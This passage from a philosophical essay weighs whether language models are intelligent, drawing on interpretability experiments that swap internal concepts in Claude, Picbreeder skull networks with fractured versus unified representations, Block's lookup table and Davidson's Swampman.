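In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each token in a model's vocabulary, they calculated the activation pattern that makes the model more likely to print that token, either next or later. They averaged the effect over a thousand texts so that each pattern reflects a general readiness to use a word rather than the word's role in one sentence. Comparing a model's activations with these patterns gives a list of words the model is ready to use, including some it never prints.

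They can also swap one pattern for another. When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears on the list, although it is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step like this, swapping the step produced the answer that matched the new step 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

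Swapping the hidden step, "spider", took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, "8", so the model seems to use the step before it has worked out the answer. This is evidence against the explanation that the pattern for "spider" simply contains some of the pattern for "8". The order was similar in arithmetic. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in successively later layers.

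Anthropic's 2025 tracing study had also found that Claude can choose a rhyme before writing the rest of the line. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, "fight" was already on the list, and Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word "morning" is the best evidence of planning, because Claude wrote it before reaching the rhyme.

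Researchers can often predict a few of a model's later words from its current activations. Rofin and colleagues infer that these predictions succeed because nearby words depend on similar information, rather than because the model plans ahead. In Google's model Gemma 2, they found that the features that mattered most for later positions were, if anything, less useful for such predictions. They may well be right about most text. The couplet is only one example, but it provides a kind of evidence that their test doesn't, because changing the later word changed an earlier one.

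Changing one entry in Block's machine would change only one reply, but Gurnee and colleagues used the same swap inside Claude to change its answers to several questions. When they replaced "France" with "China" for questions about France, such as its capital, main language and continent, Claude gave the answers for China. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the answer matching the swap ranked first in 76, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures involved words that were only weakly present before the swap.

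So one piece of information can be used in several different computations, even if the swap fails about half the time. In this respect Claude is more like McDermott's original program, whose beliefs affected many replies, than like the table he derived from it.

Claude also uses some information that this method doesn't detect. When asked how long a line was, it answered 46. After the researchers replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties, it answered 65. But when Claude only had to continue the text in lines of the right width, no numbers appeared on the list, and the same replacement didn't move the line break. Claude apparently keeps one kind of count for breaking lines and converts it into a number word when a question requires one. If something similar happens with sums, that would help explain why Claude describes carrying the 1 when it has added in another way.

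Gurnee and colleagues compare the words on the list to a "global workspace", which in one theory of the brain makes a small part of the brain's activity available for speech and reasoning. They take no position on whether models have experiences. They also say their method captures this structure only approximately. It finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and the patterns account for no more than a tenth of the variation in the activations. Most of their evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, though *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

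### Stored replies and rich processing

These experiments are enough to reject the hypothesis that language models only retrieve stored replies. Models do retrieve some, and can reproduce long passages of their training text word for word, just as someone who can do arithmetic may also know a poem by heart. But finding a memorised answer in a model is no reason to think that all its answers are memorised.

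Block's requirement of "richness" is harder to apply, because he says little about it except that it may be connected with general principles of learning and problem-solving. Millière and Buckner describe a small example of such a principle. Many transformers develop *induction heads*, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", they favour "sat". This works even for sequences that never appeared in training, so it is a general way of learning from the text at hand. But a few lines of ordinary code could do the same, and they wouldn't count as rich.

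A single brain cell wouldn't seem rich either, so it makes more sense to look at how the parts work together. Block did this when he objected to the robot with the manual, whose states don't affect one another as a person's mental states do. The swaps show that some of Claude's states affect one another in an orderly way. Claude gets from a description to "spider" and from "spider" to a number, and swapping in a different animal changes the number. No entry in the table does this much, but Block never said how much would be enough, so his argument doesn't settle whether Claude is intelligent.

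The evidence also covers only a small part of what current models do. Researchers could look for the board or the spider because they already knew what the right answer depended on. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own test, which requires someone to specify a model of the world first. For a long proof or a large program, nobody may know in advance which intermediate steps to look for, and writing one could involve much more recitation than answering the spider question, or much more reasoning.

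In 2024, Millière and Buckner found hardly any evidence from interventions on the most capable models, partly because companies don't release the weights. The Claude studies now provide some, but outsiders can't repeat them on the same models.

The failures are just as hard to generalise from. The orbit network had 109 million parameters and learned only from coordinates. A large language model's training text includes Newton's law and many worked examples of it, so the orbit experiment is weak evidence about whether such a model could apply the law to an unfamiliar problem.

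## Same outputs from different histories

Systems with different histories usually also differ in what they can do, which makes it hard to tell what their histories contribute. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied a case where the outputs match. They took a small neural network that people had bred to draw a skull, then trained another network to draw the same skull.

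### One skull, two networks

The bred network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures, each drawn by its own network, and picked the ones they liked. The site combined and randomly altered the networks behind those pictures to produce the next 15. The networks started small and gradually gained neurons and connections. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue from, and they often had no target in mind. The skull's ancestors were symmetric long before any of them looked like a skull.

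The network draws the skull one pixel at a time. Its inputs are the pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and its outputs set the pixel's colour. The picture therefore shows the network's entire input-output function for those pixels. Each neuron also has a value for every pixel, so colouring low values red and high values blue gives a picture of what that neuron does. Nobody can display a language model's neurons this completely, because there are too many possible texts.

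Kumar and colleagues trained the other network by gradient descent, the method of small, repeated weight changes that also trains language models. Gradient descent got stuck on the bred network's irregular wiring, so they converted it into an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. They then took a network with the same layers, started it from random weights, and trained it to match the skull. After 100,000 steps on all 65,536 pixels, its picture looked identical to the original.

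In the bred network, neurons in the early layers show symmetric patterns that later layers build on, and features such as the eyes, nose and mouth have separate neurons. Most neurons in the trained network instead show irregular patchworks, and the two halves of the skull don't match until the final layer.

Kumar and colleagues call a representation *unified* if the network encodes each regularity once and reuses it, and *fractured* if the network encodes the same regularity several times in unconnected pieces. A representation is *factored* if it keeps independent features separate, and *entangled* if it mixes features that should be independent. A system that counted apples by one method and bricks by another would have a fractured representation of counting. If the colour of the bricks affected the count, the representation would be entangled too.

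### What changing one weight revealed

The researchers also changed single weights and redrew the picture. In the bred network, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and another made the skull wink. In a bred network that drew an apple, one weight swung only the stem. In the trained networks, changing a weight usually distorted the whole picture and broke its symmetry.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use an example simple enough to write out. The function |x|, which drops the minus sign from a number, is the sum of two parts:

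|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose a network computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x) and multiplies the sum by a weight *k*, which is 1. Raising *k* to 1.1 changes the output from 2 to 2.2 for both x = 2 and x = −2. A fractured network could instead compute *a* × max(0, x) + *b* × max(0, −x), with *a* and *b* both equal to 1. Its outputs are the same, but their symmetry depends on two separate weights being equal, so raising only *a* to 1.1 changes the output to 2.2 for x = 2 and leaves it at 2 for x = −2.

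Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained skull is as orderly as the bred one but has its features spread across several neurons, where looking at one neuron or one weight would miss them. They recombined the neurons' values mathematically and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network looked slightly more organised after the recombination but remained far messier than the bred one.

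### How far a skull can take the argument

The comparison somewhat favours the bred network. Picbreeder's visitors saw how a picture changed each time the site altered its network, and they continued only from alterations they liked. Networks that changed in attractive ways therefore had more chances to leave descendants. It isn't surprising that altering a bred network's weights gives attractive pictures, since visitors had selected for nearly that, while gradient descent only trained its network to match one picture.

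Training on a single skull also does little to make a network learn that skulls in general are symmetric. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation, and they call their setting a toy domain. They suspect that language models have the same fault, but their evidence for this is much weaker. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three tries, but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. This may mean that it had separate methods for adding different things. But the evidence is one pair of questions put to an old model, and GPT-4 answered the animal version correctly.

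Later experiments suggest that gradient descent doesn't inevitably produce messy representations. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the bred network's pattern of connections, trained it from new random weights, and found that some neurons developed symmetric patterns. They also had some success with an ordinary trained network by repeatedly removing duplicate neurons, which cut it from 5,477 weights to 343. The results depended heavily on how many layers the network had.

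In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) changed the loss instead. A helper network tried to compress and reconstruct the main network's activity, and the main network was penalised when this was difficult. The main network, which had not been bred, drew a nearly identical butterfly with visibly more regular neurons.

Breeding does not guarantee a tidy result either. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models that can interpret images chose the pictures instead of the visitors. The resulting skull was less fractured than one from gradient descent, but no single weight neatly opened its mouth or eyes. Kumar and colleagues cite an older experiment in which a program bred networks towards a fixed target picture without human choices. Those networks needed more neurons and connections than the originals. Aiming at a fixed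 target may therefore matter more than whether the method is breeding or gradient descent.

Knowing that gradient descent trained a network is therefore a useful clue to its internal structure, but the loss function and wiring can also affect that structure. Because the two skull networks differ in mechanism as well as history, the experiment can't show that history matters in its own right. The layered copy of the bred network responds to changes exactly as the original does, even though a program filled in its weights, with no visitors or generations of ancestors.

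### The dilemma about hidden differences

If two systems give the same outputs, a critic who calls only one of them intelligent has to explain why the internal difference matters. The difference may show up later, when the systems learn something new or someone alters them. Someone who thinks behaviour is enough for intelligence can then say that the systems never had the same capacities. If the difference never shows up in anything the systems do, it is unclear why it should affect whether they are intelligent.

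Kumar and colleagues think fractured representations will make a system worse at generalising, creating and learning, even if its outputs match those of a system without them. They compare this to two students who both get top marks in a mathematics olympiad, only one of whom goes on to discover anything.

Lehman and Stanley tested the claim about learning. They trained skull networks on only part of the picture, gradually opening the mouth and closing it again 30 times, and checked how much the rest of the skull had changed. The bred network still drew the face, while the conventionally trained one gradually lost it, even though they had searched for the best settings for training it. The same happened with changes to a butterfly and an apple.

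The damage comes mainly from entanglement. The fractured formula with separate weights *a* and *b* would pass this test, because training on positive numbers would change only *a* and leave the outputs for negative numbers unchanged. In a network with entangled features, weights that help redraw the mouth also affect the forehead.

The bred network lost its advantage when the new picture had an X painted on one side, a change that didn't fit anything the network had encoded. Most of the other target pictures were made by changing a weight in the bred network, which might have made them unusually easy for it. Lehman and Stanley therefore used an image-editing model to make a skull with a smaller nose and another with an open mouth. The bred network still forgot less, although some other edited targets worked less well.

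In another test, they added spare neurons to the bred networks without changing the pictures the networks produced. The more neurons they added, the more the networks forgot. Because the starting outputs were the same, this is good evidence that the internal organisation causes the difference. Sheppard and colleagues found that their extra loss also helped a transformer. It learned to solve unfamiliar division problems in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, in about a twelfth of the usual training steps.

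A defender of behavioural sufficiency can accept all these results. Block's definition covers any sequence of inputs, and lessons are inputs. If the system includes the program that trains the network, the bred and trained skulls respond differently to the same lesson, so they have different input-output functions. They matched only over a narrow range of inputs, as the stored table and the carrying program do on two-digit sums.

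This reply is harder to apply to language models than to people. A person learns from whatever happens to her, so it is natural to count her learning as behaviour. But a company usually fixes a language model's weights before releasing it, and the training program is separate software. Two training programs could also give the same network different abilities to learn, so the defender has to say which program counts as part of the system. This problem doesn't arise when a model with fixed weights learns a new game from text it is given, because the model itself is plainly doing the learning.

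Changes that researchers make by hand are harder to treat as behaviour. Block's account of capacities allows for internal states such as intact fuses, so a defender could try to add the condition "if this weight were 0.1 higher". But a complete list of what would happen under every change to every weight would describe the mechanism in detail, so counting all of it as behaviour would mean accepting most of psychologism.

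Counting learning as behaviour also doesn't remove Block's counterexample, since an even larger imaginary table could store replies for every possible course of lessons.

Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, observes that different internal mechanisms can agree on everything observable, even when someone intervenes on the observable parts. He defines intelligence as the ability to build and improve explanations, so he has a reason to care about what goes on inside. But a system that could improve its explanations would presumably respond to criticism differently from one that couldn't, and that difference would be observable.

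Block thinks his table would lack intelligence even if no question or lesson could expose the lack. A hidden difference in processing isn't enough to justify this view, because a multiplier that works in binary also differs from one that works in decimal, and nobody thinks this makes one of them more intelligent. A critic who takes Block's position must also explain why a particular kind of processing counts as thought. Block's reason for excluding the table is that looking up a finished reply is too simple, and McDermott disagrees with him on this point.

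This matters less in practice than it seems to. A difference that no test has exposed could still show up in a later one. The skull networks looked identical until Lehman and Stanley gave them something to learn.

### A duplicate with no past

Some philosophers make the stronger claim that a system needs the right past to have thoughts at all. To test this, we have to keep the mechanism the same as well as the outputs.

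In his 1987 paper *Knowing One's Own Mind*, Donald Davidson imagines that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, called Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference.

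Davidson argues that Swampman can't recognise his friends, because he has never met them. Nor can he mean "house" by the sound "house", because he never learned that sound in connection with houses. Davidson concludes that Swampman's sounds mean nothing and that he has no thoughts. If this is right, two systems can match in their outputs, their mechanisms and how they would respond to every lesson, yet only one of them may have a mind.

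Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed theories of how the past could matter this much. Both start from the fact that a thought can be wrong. A fuel gauge that reads "full" when the tank is empty is wrong only because it is supposed to show how much fuel there is. A piece of metal that happened to form in the same shape wouldn't be right or wrong about anything. Millikan and Dretske argue that selection and learning give brain states a similar job without a designer.

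Millikan holds that what a signal represents depends on what had to be true for its users to succeed in the past. A honeybee's dance sends other bees in a certain direction. Bees inherited this system because their ancestors found nectar when the dance matched its location, so the dance represents where the nectar is. If a bee dances wrongly and sends others where there is no nectar, the dance still represents nectar there, so it is false.

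Dretske puts more weight on learning within a single lifetime. Suppose a jay eats a monarch butterfly, gets sick and avoids monarchs from then on. A brain state that responds to the look of a monarch now makes the jay stay away because that look came with a nasty meal, so the state has acquired the function of indicating monarchs. When a harmless butterfly with similar markings triggers the state, the jay has made a mistake.

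Swampman's brain states have no such past, so on both theories they start out representing nothing. Millikan accepted this conclusion in 1984, before Davidson's paper, although she allowed that an accidental double might be conscious. Dretske's theory allows Swampman to acquire beliefs as he learns from his surroundings.

### States about spiders, or about text

Critics of language models can use these theories to make a better argument than "it only predicts text". They can argue that training kept whatever helped to predict text, so the function of the model's states is to track text and nothing else.

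Claude has an internal state that corresponds to "spider", which helps it answer how many legs a web-spinning animal has. If a base model has a similar state, it is there because it helped predict passages about spiders. If spiders had six legs but everything people wrote had stayed the same, training on this text would have produced exactly the same weights, because what the model learned depended on spiders only through what people wrote. The jay learned from the butterflies themselves, and wouldn't have learned to avoid monarchs if they had looked the same but tasted fine.

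Patrick Butlin reaches a similar conclusion in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021). He argues that a pure language model can't represent concrete objects because it only performs linguistic tasks. He thinks a chatbot could do better if its task concerned the world outside language, and that it could then borrow human concepts through conversation, much as people borrow concepts from experts.

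Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière are more optimistic in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They too require that a state carry information about something in the world and have been selected for doing so. They argue that training on human feedback can meet this condition, because people often reward answers for being true, and an answer about spiders is true only if it matches the facts about spiders.

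A critic can repeat the test here. If spiders had six legs but raters still believed they had eight, training would produce the same weights, so perhaps the model's states track only what raters believe. This worry is fair for answers that nobody checks, but it applies less to a model that learns by running programs or experiments, whose results don't depend on anyone's beliefs. A very strict version of the test would also cast doubt on what animals can represent. A rat learns from the taste of food, and a convincing artificial sweetener would teach it the same lesson as sugar, but few people would conclude that the rat can represent only tastes.

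A model's words may also connect to the world in a way that doesn't depend on what training selected for. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen draw on the idea that words get their reference from a community and its history. Someone who has only heard the name "Peano", and has false beliefs about him, can still ask a question about the mathematician, because the name reached her through a chain of speakers that goes back to him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the text in a model's training data has this kind of history too, which may be enough for the model's words to refer.

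It is debatable whether a model takes part in the community in the right way, since a parrot that repeats "Peano" presumably isn't talking about him. But the six-legged spiders don't count against this view, because people who believed something false about spiders would still be talking about spiders, and so might a model that learned the belief from them.

What a base model's states are about depends on which of these theories is right. The states are mainly about text if their content comes from what training selected for, but they can be about spiders if it comes from the history of words.

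### What a state is about, and whether its owner is intelligent

Many people find it obvious that Swampman thinks. He could find his way out of the swamp, repair a radio and spot a mistake in a proof he had never seen. A doctor who learned that her patient had formed in a swamp a few days earlier would be unlikely to conclude that he couldn't understand her.

Defenders of the historical theories reply that intuitions about such a strange case shouldn't decide between theories of ordinary minds. Biologists classify hearts partly by what they evolved to do, so a lump of muscle that formed by accident might not count as a heart in that sense, even if it pumped blood. This is a reasonable defence of a scientific classification, but a patient who needed a pump would have no reason to care where the lump came from. If intelligence is more like pumping blood than like being a heart, then Swampman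 is intelligent.

The historical theories are also mainly about what a state represents, not whether the system that has it is intelligent. Suppose the predicting network and the rewarded network from the two-digit sums ended up with identical weights, and both gave 75 a probability of 0.1 after "37+48=". If one text in ten contains that mistake, that probability is exactly right for the predicting network but a small error for the rewarded network. Their histories give them different standards of success, but they are equally good at arithmetic.

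Someone might object that the questions can't be separated completely. A thinker reasons by moving from some thoughts to others, and a thought has to be about something. If Swampman's states represent nothing, perhaps he only appears to reason. This is the best argument for counting history as part of intelligence, and anyone who accepts both Davidson's conclusion and this view of reasoning has to deny that Swampman is intelligent.

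But on Dretske's theory, Swampman would gradually acquire thoughts as he learned about his new surroundings. This is odd because he could already solve the same problems by the same steps on his first day, so gaining thoughts wouldn't make him any better at solving them. It seems more plausible that he could reason from the start and that his past affects only what some of his thoughts are about. Block takes this view of the swamp brain he imagines, which he calls arguably intelligent although it can't think about the Pantheon.

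### The table that nobody wrote

Block says that to recognise that his lookup-table machine lacks intelligence, we need a "partly etiological" notion of intelligent behaviour, one that takes account of the behaviour's causes. The causes that matter to him are the steps that produce each reply, not the machine's history. He also denies intelligence to a table that came about by accident.

The same goes for his growing version of the table, meant for a test with no time limit, because he points out that the new entries could in principle appear by themselves. A machine using that table could then continue a conversation forever without programmers and, in his view, without intelligence.

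Together, Swampman and the accidental table let us vary mechanism and history separately.

| | Ordinary history | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| **The processing of a human brain** | Davidson | Swampman |
| **Looking up stored replies** | Block's table, written by programmers | The same table, written by nobody |

If Davidson is right, nothing in the right-hand column has thoughts. If Block is right, nothing in the bottom row is intelligent, though he would probably accept that everything in the top row is. If the accidental lookup table were unintelligent because it lacked a suitable past, Swampman would be unintelligent too. So most people who judge that Swampman thinks and the lookup table doesn't are responding to how each of them works.

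History can still affect whether the words in the bottom row mean anything. When the programmers' table answers a question about gardening with "Only in spring", it prints words chosen by a person who knew about gardens. Nobody chose the same words in the accidental table, and they may mean nothing until someone reads them. So a table could produce meaningful words without being intelligent, and Swampman could be intelligent even if some of his words lack their usual meaning. A language model's text has a human history like that of the programmers' table, but this can't make the model intelligent any more than it can the table.
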